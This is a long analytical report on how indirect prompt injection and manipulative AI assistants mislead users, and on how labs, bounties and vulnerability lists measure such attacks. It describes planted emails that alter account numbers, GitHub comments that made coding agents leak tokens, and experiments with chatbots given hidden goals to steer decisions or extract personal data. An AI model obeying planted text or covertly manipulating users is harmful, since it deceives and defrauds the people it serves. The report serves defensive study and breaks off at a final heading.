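In both coding tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic adds a filter that looks for requests about hacking and passes them to Opus 4.8. The older model produced 95% of the valid responses in the first test and handled about 64% of requests in the second. The second test's results imply that attacks on Opus 4.8 worked nearly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

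A filter meant to stop people misusing a strong model exposed users to a weaker one. The results don't show that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter did not choose requests at random, and the ones it let through may have contained easier attacks. For a customer deciding whether to use the product, the overall attack success rate is what matters, since customers get the filter too.

In the Fable 5.1 coding test, turning on Anthropic's detectors cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, Anthropic's full set of protections stopped all 1,100 attempts across 110 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, zero failures in 110 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%.

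### OpenAI's figures and the newest models

OpenAI also tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which direct prompt injection succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect prompt injection succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The indirect rates for two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, were slightly lower, at 3.32% and 2.94%. TechRepublic notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the odds of a breach at a company using the model.

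The indirect figure is closer to Maria's situation, since she is not trying to break her own assistant.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The percentages for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1 date from late summer, so either company's current model may do better or worse.

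Comparing 3.77% with 0.1% or 56.87% is also not a valid way to rank the two companies, because the attackers, scenarios and safeguards all differ. A fair comparison would change one of these at a time. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes an adaptive method for isolating variables in this way, based on a study of 14 models.

### Which outcomes laboratories measure

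Anthropic lists the harms in Gray Swan's benchmark as theft of private data, destruction of data, takeover of a system and unintended payments. The first is disclosure and the rest are execution. Anthropic gives one success rate for all four, so a company that mainly fears leaks can't tell whether leaks are more or less common than unintended payments. Separate figures would be easy to produce because each scenario has a known target.

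The original competition scored concealment, but Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 do not show how often the agent hid a successful attack from the user. If two models each take the harmful action in 1% of attempts, the one that always reports it is safer than the one that never does, but a single rate for harmful actions would not show the difference.

Belief attacks that need no harmful action get even less attention. If a planted email changes only the supplier's account number in Maria's summary, a test that checks for unwanted actions will count the attack as failed.

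OpenAI tests whether its models mislead users when no attacker is involved. Its card for GPT-6 Astra puts prompt injection under robustness and deceptive interactions with users under alignment, where one of the tests involves a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which covers whether a model reports that an obstacle stopped its work. A model could pass these tests and refuse to send any unwanted email, yet still repeat a false account number that an attacker had planted.

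An outside test by the security vendor Reco comes closer. It scored Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on several kinds of attack, including one Reco calls output integrity, which covers misleading answers. The two models earned nearly identical safety scores in different ways. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time. Opus 4.8 did so only 1% of the time and tended to point out the planted instruction and explain why it would not follow it. An empty response and an explanation both avoid a false statement, but only the explanation would warn Maria that someone had sent her a hostile email.

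Laboratories could use methods they already have to measure how often belief attacks change what an assistant tells the user. They could give the assistant the same inbox with and without the planted text, repeat each request several times, and count how often the account number changes or the fraud warning disappears. A program could check the number and a second model could check whether the warning is missing, much as in the competition.

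Without human participants, it is harder to test whether a person would believe the altered summary. Anthropic had this problem in a different evaluation, where it instructed a version of its model without the usual safety training to run political influence campaigns on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Anthropic still classed the result as inconclusive because Claude had also played the people the campaigns were meant to persuade.

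## Experiments on people: whether users notice and believe

To find out whether people believe altered answers, researchers have to test those answers on real people. They also need a comparison group that uses an honest assistant or none, because people change their minds and make poor choices even without an attack. Some of the experiments measured whether users noticed anything wrong, and others measured whether their opinions or choices changed. These outcomes differ because a person can notice that an answer is slanted and still be swayed by it.

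### Do users notice a compromised agent?

The test closest to Maria's situation is *Are You Sure?*, in which 303 people recruited online each completed three of nine tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, a travel agent inflated the price of one option to push a preferred company. In a third, an email agent leaked private information in an automatic reply and then deleted the reply.

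Afterwards, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether participants had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed something, including those who answered "unsure". Only 2.7% also described the attack correctly.

The 8.6% is almost certainly a share of tasks, not of participants as the paper presents it. It matches 47 of that group's 549 tasks, whereas no whole number of its 183 participants gives 8.6%. Across all the groups, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, so noticing at least once was less rare than the 8.6% suggests. The rate per task is still the better guide to how often a single attack would go unnoticed.

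The study's main weakness is that every participant faced attacks. Some people would probably find something odd in an uncompromised agent's work too, but no group used one, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If it were 5%, most of the 8.6% would be false alarms. Without that group, the study also can't show how many participants chose a worse candidate or a more expensive trip because of the attack.

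IT professionals noticed the attack less often than other users (6.8% of tasks against 9.6%), which the researchers call an "expert's paradox", but a gap that small could easily be chance. People who had said beforehand that they often checked AI output noticed about as often as people who had not (8.3% against 8.2%). Participants who distrusted the agent's answers during the task noticed far more often than those who trusted them (23% against 7%), but noticing the attack may have caused the distrust.

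### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. Maria would make an error of commission if she paid the account named in a false summary even though the supplier's email gave a different one, and an error of omission if she did nothing because the summary left out a fraud warning.

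The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

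| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong after a bad suggestion. Part of each drop comes from losing good advice and part from following bad advice, but the table does not include unaided readings, so it cannot show how much each contributed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below its baseline, so bad advice can be worse than none.

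People don't always defer, however. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI system's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the cases where the system disagreed, and in 0.3% where it agreed. Unlike someone who reads a summary instead of the original messages, they had already committed to a judgement of their own before seeing the system's.

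*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial of a medical chatbot, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. It is weaker evidence that they would have caught a planted error, because the trial did not plant any.

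### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

An assistant can influence its users without giving them an answer to accept. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided, while the others saw text suggested by GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

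In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The researchers expressed the difference as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two group averages by the spread of individual answers:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The favourable assistant had an effect of d = 0.22 and the critical one d = 0.19, both small by the usual convention. The effect on what people wrote was larger, at about 0.5. Those who wrote fastest shifted the most, so some participants had probably accepted suggestions to save time, but the slant also affected people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

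Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% thought so when the assistant agreed with them, and 30% when it disagreed. Only about 14% guessed that the researchers might be studying the assistant's effect on opinions, which makes it less likely that participants changed their answers to please the researchers.

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published two further experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how they addressed some of the earlier study's weaknesses. In the experiment on standardised testing in schools, autocomplete suggestions moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing, without autocomplete, had a weaker effect, so new information can't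 fully explain the change.

In the other experiment, the researchers measured participants' opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks beforehand. The control group's views did not change, while people with a biased assistant moved towards its position. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

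About 30% of participants in the testing experiment accepted no suggested words, but their views shifted too. Reading the suggestions may be enough to change people's views. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because these participants chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the others to begin with.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central activity, which left writers less time to form ideas. They still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but being able to reject each sentence gives writers little protection if the assistant has already chosen what they think about.

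Similar effects occur in conversation. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans discussed American politics with a chatbot that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, without knowing which. The slanted versions changed opinions and decisions even among people with opposing politics.

### Assistants that steer a decision

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an assistant could talk people into a bad choice. Their 233 participants considered three imaginary situations, involving either purchases or emotional problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an assistant for at least ten turns.

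All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One tried to help the user, one had a hidden goal of promoting a particular harmful option, and one had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often participants changed their preferred option.

| Change after the conversation | Helpful assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
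| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

More than a quarter of purchase decisions got worse even with the helpful assistant, without manipulation, so the hidden goal added about 33 percentage points rather than 61. The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (62.3% and 35.8%), which would reduce the gap to about 27 points. Either way the effect is large, although each group had only about 40 people.

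The list of tactics made no clear difference to people's choices, but it may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people with the tactical assistant (about 11 people) mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% (about 5) of those whose assistant had only the hidden goal and none of those with the helpful assistant. With so few people, the difference between the two manipulative assistants could be chance. The researchers had not asked about motives, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention. Most people rated even the manipulative assistants as helpful.

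In a much larger project, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants discussed a topic with the model or read information cards, then decided whether to commit money in line with their final view. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed by country and subject.

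Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a covert goal in both versions they tested, but told it to use manipulative techniques in only one. How often the model used these techniques did not consistently predict its success, so a monitor that counts manipulative phrases could miss an effective attack. The control group's cards also favoured one side, so the experiment is a strict test of whether conversation adds anything to slanted information, but it does not measure the total effect of receiving such information.

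### How far can a conversation move someone?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, provide the most precise estimates. They had 19 language models try to persuade British adults on 707 political issues, in experiments with 76,977 participants. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for a combination of model, prompt and training chosen to be as persuasive as possible.

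A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, so an average shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four. That is a lasting change of opinion, but an attacker who wants Maria to pay a false invoice needs her to believe the invoice is real only until she pays.

Several feared techniques had little effect on persuasion. Giving the model personal information about the user added 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two established methods of political persuasion, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which added 2.29 points. Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive but often less accurate.

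Inaccuracy itself may not have increased persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was not significantly more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of lying. The test also concerned political opinions, on which people have values and prior knowledge. Maria has no existing opinion about a new account number and little reason to doubt it.

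Format also affects persuasion. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A sentence planted in an email summary is more like the message than the conversation. An attacker who controls only that sentence can't answer the reader's doubts, unless it gets the reader to call a number or visit a site.

### Chatbots that ask for personal information

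Chatbots can also influence users to disclose personal information. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three open models with one of four sets of instructions. The benign chatbots had ordinary instructions. The direct ones asked for personal details at every turn, and the "user-benefit" ones answered the user's question before asking. The reciprocal ones also offered sympathy, reassurance and stories about other people's experiences. Participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards.

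All three malicious types collected significantly more personal data than the benign chatbots, mostly details such as age, hobbies and country. More than 90% of people who used them revealed something, though that figure excludes people who barely interacted with their chatbot. When the researchers instead showed people a form that asked for details in return for a more personal chat, only 24% gave any.

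The benign chatbots rarely asked for personal details, which may explain much of why they obtained less data than the malicious ones. The malicious types are easier to compare with one another because they asked about equally often. The direct and user-benefit chatbots obtained the most data, but people found them intrusive and gave them more false answers. One participant felt "interrogated". The reciprocal chatbots obtained less, and participants trusted them about as much as they trusted the benign ones.

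Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against the recruitment platform's records. Of the 40 people they could confirm had given false details, 33 had used a direct or user-benefit chatbot, 4 a reciprocal one and 3 a benign one. Counting disclosed items would therefore overstate how well the direct and user-benefit chatbots worked. A thief who wants someone's real employer or home town may do better with the reciprocal chatbot.

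These chatbots were malicious from the start. In an attack like the one by Greshake and colleagues, a legitimate assistant must first follow the planted text, and the experiment provides evidence only about what happens later, when the user answers. It also does not show how many people would reveal a password or a bank number, which would be more valuable to an attacker than a hobby.

### Warnings, disclaimers and source links

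*Are You Sure?* compared three kinds of warning. Participants noticed something in 8.6% of tasks in the group that saw a disclaimer at the start, 20.0% in the group that saw a small reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% in the group that got an alert interrupting them when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 24% of the first group confirmed having seen the disclaimer.

The benefit of interruption depended on the task:

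| Task | Noticed with disclaimer | Noticed with alert |
|---|---|---|
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

The researchers suggest that alerts work best when the user can easily check the output. A person can read through a cover letter in a minute, but has to look up every price to check a travel plan. This explanation is plausible, but only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is 3 people. The paper also reports the group sizes inconsistently, as roughly 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another, which leaves some doubt about how comparable the groups were.

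The alert had a large advantage over most real warnings because it appeared when something was wrong. Even so, participants reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of the tasks. A deployed system would also interrupt people over harmless output, and they might learn to dismiss the alerts. Some participants who missed an attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

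In the autocomplete experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants that the AI was biased before they wrote, and told others afterwards. Neither approach reduced the AI's influence, according to *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of their paper. Science News reports that a disclaimer like ChatGPT's notice about mistakes did not protect people either. That experiment divided its 1,097 participants into several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

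These results are consistent with the better performance of alerts, which helped people notice a problem. The autocomplete study measured whether attitudes changed, and knowing about a bias did not prevent the change. Noticing may be enough when the problem is a false account number, because Maria can telephone the supplier, but a person whose opinion has shifted has no such fact to check.

None of these experiments tested source links. A link beside each statement could make checking easier. Maria, for example, could open the supplier's original email. Links would help less with omissions, such as a missing fraud warning, because there is no statement to attach a link to. If the attacker wrote the source, as with fake customer-service numbers, a user who followed the link would find the same false information. Researchers have tested a similar remedy, explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and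 resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

In a simple, direct test, researchers could give participants an inbox and an assistant's summary of it, change one account number in half the summaries, and count how many people prepare a payment to the wrong account. They could also add links to the source emails for a random half of each group, to see whether people click them and whether clicking prevents the error.

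### From paid participants to real users

Participants earn a fixed fee and usually lose nothing by being wrong, so they have a reason to hurry. Maria would take more care over her firm's money than over an imaginary fitness tracker. In this respect, experiments such as Sabour's probably overstate the danger. Akbulut and colleagues reduced the problem by including decisions about real money.

The studies also paid people for attention that an attacker may not get. Sabour and colleagues required ten turns of conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues at least five. Hackenburg and colleagues required only two, and participants stayed for seven on average, but the researchers doubt that many people would sustain a demanding political discussion outside a survey. This objection applies less to summaries, which people read because they take little effort.

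Habit probably helps the attacker. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw only ten correct suggestions before the errors began, whereas Maria may have read accurate summaries every morning for a year. Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a laboratory where 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong, so she has less reason to stay alert. In *Are You Sure?*, people who had never had a bad experience with AI noticed attacks in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for everyone else.

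In the same study, 89% of participants had a university degree and 70% were under 35. Those aged 35 or over noticed less often than younger participants (5.5% against 9.4%), so a sample closer to the general population might have done worse. Most of these experiments also lasted only one session, too short to show whether someone who discovers one false answer becomes more careful or goes back to trusting the assistant.

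## Vulnerability records, bug bounties and surveys: what gets counted

Security teams use public lists of known flaws to help decide what to repair, and the bug bounties companies offer influence what outside researchers look for. Both systems developed in response to stolen data and hijacked computers, so they handle disclosure and execution more easily than false answers.

### What a severity score measures

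Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of software flaws. Each entry has a number, so that a vendor's notice and a scanning program can refer to the same flaw. Vendors often assign the numbers for their own products. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the entry for EchoLeak, the attack in which a stranger's email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Microsoft published the entry in June 2025 as an "Information Disclosure Vulnerability".

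Most entries also have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with its effect on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). In version 3.1, which Microsoft used for EchoLeak, a rater marks each effect as none (0), low (0.22) or high (0.56). The formula combines them as follows:

combined effect = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

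Microsoft rated EchoLeak's effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. These ratings give 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1), or about 0.66, which a further formula converts to 4.72 points. EchoLeak gets the maximum 3.89 points for ease of attack because Microsoft judged that an attacker needed no account and no help from the user. The formula multiplies the sum of these points by 1.08 because the flaw affected more than the component that contained it. The result is 9.3, which counts as critical.

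Raters can disagree about the severity of even a leak. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a second score for EchoLeak, 7.5, based on the assumption that the flaw doesn't affect integrity or anything beyond the flawed component.

A false summary would be much harder to score. The formula itself does not favour disclosure, since a high effect on integrity adds as much as a high effect on confidentiality. The CVSS specification also defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, which a false account number clearly damages. But its rating levels ask how far the attacker can modify data, so a rater would first have to decide whether Maria's summary counts as protected data. If the attack were otherwise rated like EchoLeak but leaked nothing, the score would depend on that decision:

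| Rater's view of the false summary | Effect on integrity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is not protected information | None | 0 |
| The attacker changed a limited amount of information | Low | 5.8 (medium) |
| The changed detail has direct, serious consequences | High | 8.6 (high) |

A flaw that scores 0 is unlikely to get an entry. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS suits many AI security flaws but that harmful output needs a separate score based on the outcome for each customer. This approach might produce more sensible ratings, but scores that differ by customer would be harder to compare in a public list.

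A high score also does not mean anyone has exploited the flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot leak with the same 9.3 rating. It lists the flaw as not exploited and gives an estimated 0.5% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. We therefore can't estimate the number of attacks by counting critical entries.

### How Microsoft classifies a manipulated answer

Microsoft avoids the scoring problem by treating manipulated answers separately in its severity rules. If planted instructions let an attacker take another user's data or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates the flaw critical if the attack requires no action from the user and important if it requires a click. If the instructions only influence the output, Microsoft classes the flaw as a "content-related issue" and assesses it under its responsible AI principles.

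Under these rules, an email that leaks the salary review from Maria's mailbox could count as a critical flaw, while one that replaces a supplier's account number in her summary would count as a content issue, even though the wrong account number could easily cost her firm more.

Microsoft treats false output differently when an attacker has tampered with a model's training. It rates poisoning a model that generates content for other users as critical, even if the only result is misleading text. A poisoned model could mislead everyone who uses it, while a planted email might mislead only one person, so the distinction is arguably reasonable. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, and Microsoft's prompt injection rule makes no exception for attacks that reach many users.

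### What bug bounties pay for

Google began a dedicated bug-bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays up to $20,000 for rogue actions, meaning attacks that change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for theft of sensitive data. Phishing enablement, the category closest to user belief, pays at most $5,000, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. A bonus for exceptional reports can raise the top payout to $30,000.

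The phishing category is narrow. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* explains that the attacker must inject HTML, the code that lays out a web page, into a Google-branded site. The HTML must persist, reach other users and appear without a warning that a user wrote it. A false security warning in a Gemini email summary would probably not qualify, because the attacker changes the model's text rather than the page's code. Planted memories are more likely to qualify, because Google also accepts attacks that persistently manipulate a victim's "AI environment".

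Google says that a bounty programme is not the right format for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, write that the feedback button inside each product records details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model, such as the model version and the user's context. This is a good reason to collect reports through the product, but it does not explain why a researcher who finds a way to plant false answers should not be paid.

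Google's earlier rules were broader on this point. A March 2025 copy of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excludes misleading content that people generate in their own sessions, but accepts prompt injection into tools whose responses are "used to make decisions that directly affect victim users". That could cover a planted instruction that changes a job applicant's score. Google also considered how likely the victim was to discover the attack when it set the reward, so concealing an attack could increase the reward. SecurityWeek's list of what the new programme covers has no equivalent to the rule on decisions.

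Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers up to $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for information disclosure and $8,000 for inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection. It does not normally pay for content issues or leaked system prompts. Its stated aim is to find technical flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security. For a month in early 2026, Microsoft ran a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that reads employees' email. That bounty also excluded inaccurate content, though researchers can still report such content to Microsoft's security team as "AI derived harm".

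OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March for problems that might not count as security vulnerabilities. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may also pay for other flaws that lead directly to user harm, if the researcher can identify a specific remedy. A planted phone number that sends users to a scammer might qualify, but OpenAI decides case by case.

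The attack must also work at least half the time. This spares OpenAI from investigating results that may never recur, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could do a lot of damage when used on many people. A malicious email that works 10% of the time would still affect about 100 of every 1,000 recipients whose assistants read it.

Anthropic limits its main bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes "issues related to model content and responses", including hallucinations, and directs researchers to a separate email address for safety problems. The policy does not mention false answers that a third party has planted, but the exclusion seems broad enough to cover them.

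Mozilla's 0DIN programme has the bounty that most clearly puts a price on misleading content. Its *Program Scope* sorts flaws in AI applications into unauthorised reading, writing and execution, and puts flaws that affect only the output on a separate list for models. On that list, 0DIN offers $5,000 for "content manipulation", which includes injecting misleading elements into what a model reads or produces. However, it marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace, the product in the false-warning attack that 0DIN published in 2025.

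| Programme | Disclosure | Execution | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Up to $15,000 | Up to $20,000 | Up to $5,000, for a narrow kind of phishing |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Up to $12,000 | Up to $30,000, for code injection | Normally nothing |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Up to $7,500 | Up to $7,500 | Case by case |
| Anthropic, main bounty | Accepted if the flaw is in infrastructure or code | Accepted on the same terms | Apparently excluded |
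| 0DIN | $1,000 to $5,000 | $2,500 to $15,000 | $5,000, for some models |

The companies have a practical reason to be cautious, because models make mistakes constantly and a programme that paid for every false answer would soon be overwhelmed. Google already has this problem with ordinary software. It stopped accepting some reports in its open-source programme after a surge in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

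A company can separate attacks from ordinary mistakes by comparing the AI system's answers with and without the text an attacker planted. It could pay bounties only for reports that include this comparison and show an effect on another person's session.

### Bounties without public warnings

In April 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that three companies had paid bounties for reports of serious flaws without warning users. The researcher Aonan Guan had planted instructions in the titles, bug reports and comments that coding agents read on GitHub. Agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, then revealed passwords and access tokens. Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of the three assigned a CVE number or published an advisory, a public notice that tells users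 which versions are affected.

The report seems credible, although coverage in several outlets adds little confirmation. ThreatCluster carries the original story from The Register, which also relies on an interview with Guan. But Guan named the products, so any of the companies could have disproved the claim by pointing to an advisory. Anthropic's bounty policy also offers $100 for reports that lead it to describe a risk in its documentation, which The Next Web says it did. The match supports the report but doesn't prove it, because that version of the policy is dated six months after Guan's payment.

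According to The Next Web, Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10, slightly higher than EchoLeak. A company can therefore consider a disclosure flaw critical and still leave it out of the public list. Another Anthropic tool, which connects agents to code repositories, has three CVE numbers, so the omission was not part of a general refusal to issue them.

The decision also left the users who most needed a warning without one. Microsoft published a CVE entry for EchoLeak even though customers had nothing to install. Guan's attacks, by contrast, affected tools that programmers add to their own projects, and some programmers keep those tools at one version so that an update can't break anything. Guan told The Register that some users were still on a vulnerable version. Without a CVE number, their vulnerability scanners would not alert them.

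Researchers can publish their own findings, as Guan did, but companies set different conditions. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* says "we buy bugs, not silence", though Google expects time to fix a flaw before publication. Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before they disclose anything. Reports about misleading answers more likely belong in its separate model safety bounty, which requires a non-disclosure agreement, according to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

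Bounty payouts are no better as a measure of attacks. Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws by October 2025. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards. If the first total includes that event, most of the money came from it, and the total mainly reflects when Google invited people to look for flaws.

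### What incident databases hold

Incident databases cover a wider range of harms than CVE, so belief attacks are easier to find in them. For example, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both include Alex Rivlin's call to a fake cruise-line number. But these databases depend largely on news coverage, so they miss leaks and false answers that nobody reports.

The OECD also has an entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory. It classes the practice as an incident with reputational and public-interest harm. Its AI-generated summary refers to over 50 companies, although Microsoft counted 31. The entry also treats the harm as having occurred, but Microsoft had evidence only of attempts.

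MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has case studies of all three outcomes and labels each as a real incident or an exercise. In one exercise that closely resembles the attack on Maria, researchers at the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give the attacker's bank details when a user asked for a supplier's. ATLAS is useful for showing how such an attack works step by step. But its editors choose cases to illustrate techniques, so the number of cases of each kind does not show how common that kind is.

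### Surveys that start from a data breach

Surveys can reach organisations that never publicise an attack, but the choice of respondents can affect which outcomes appear. The *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, sponsored by IBM and researched by the Ponemon Institute, covered 600 organisations. Of these, 13% reported breaches of AI models or applications, and another 8% did not know whether they had experienced one. Among the AI-related incidents, 60% led to compromised data and 31% to disrupted operations.

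Every organisation in the sample had already suffered a data breach, so the 13% is not the share of all organisations whose AI systems have been attacked. The sample also excluded any firm whose only loss came from a misleading answer. IBM has an interest in the subject because it sells security products, but the sample selection is the larger problem for comparing outcomes.

To compare the three kinds of compromise fairly, a survey would need to sample organisations that use AI assistants, whether or not they had suffered a breach. It could ask separately whether an outsider had caused an assistant to reveal data, take an unwanted action or give a false answer that someone relied on. It could also ask how the organisation found out, because a firm that never compares summaries with their sources will report no false ones.

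### Why leaks are more likely to be reported

The law gives organisations a reason to look for leaks and report them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation generally has to notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Every US state has its own breach notification law.

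These laws do not cover every disclosure attack. Theft of source code that contains no personal data, for example, may not require a notice. The laws can cover some execution attacks, because the EU defines a breach to include the unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data. If an attacker made an assistant delete a firm's only copy of its customer records, the firm might have to report it.

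Companies have no general duty to tell users that an outsider has influenced an assistant's answers. The EU's AI Act has rules for reporting serious incidents, but they cover high-risk systems and harm such as death or serious damage to property. A false summary of an invoice would not normally qualify.

Suppose Maria reads such a summary and pays 4,000 euros to the wrong account. Her firm would probably tell its bank and perhaps the police, who would have good reason to record the case as invoice fraud. Unless someone compared the summary with the original email, nobody would know the assistant was involved, and the case would not reach a vulnerability list or an AI incident database.

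## Defences: what has been proved and what has been tested

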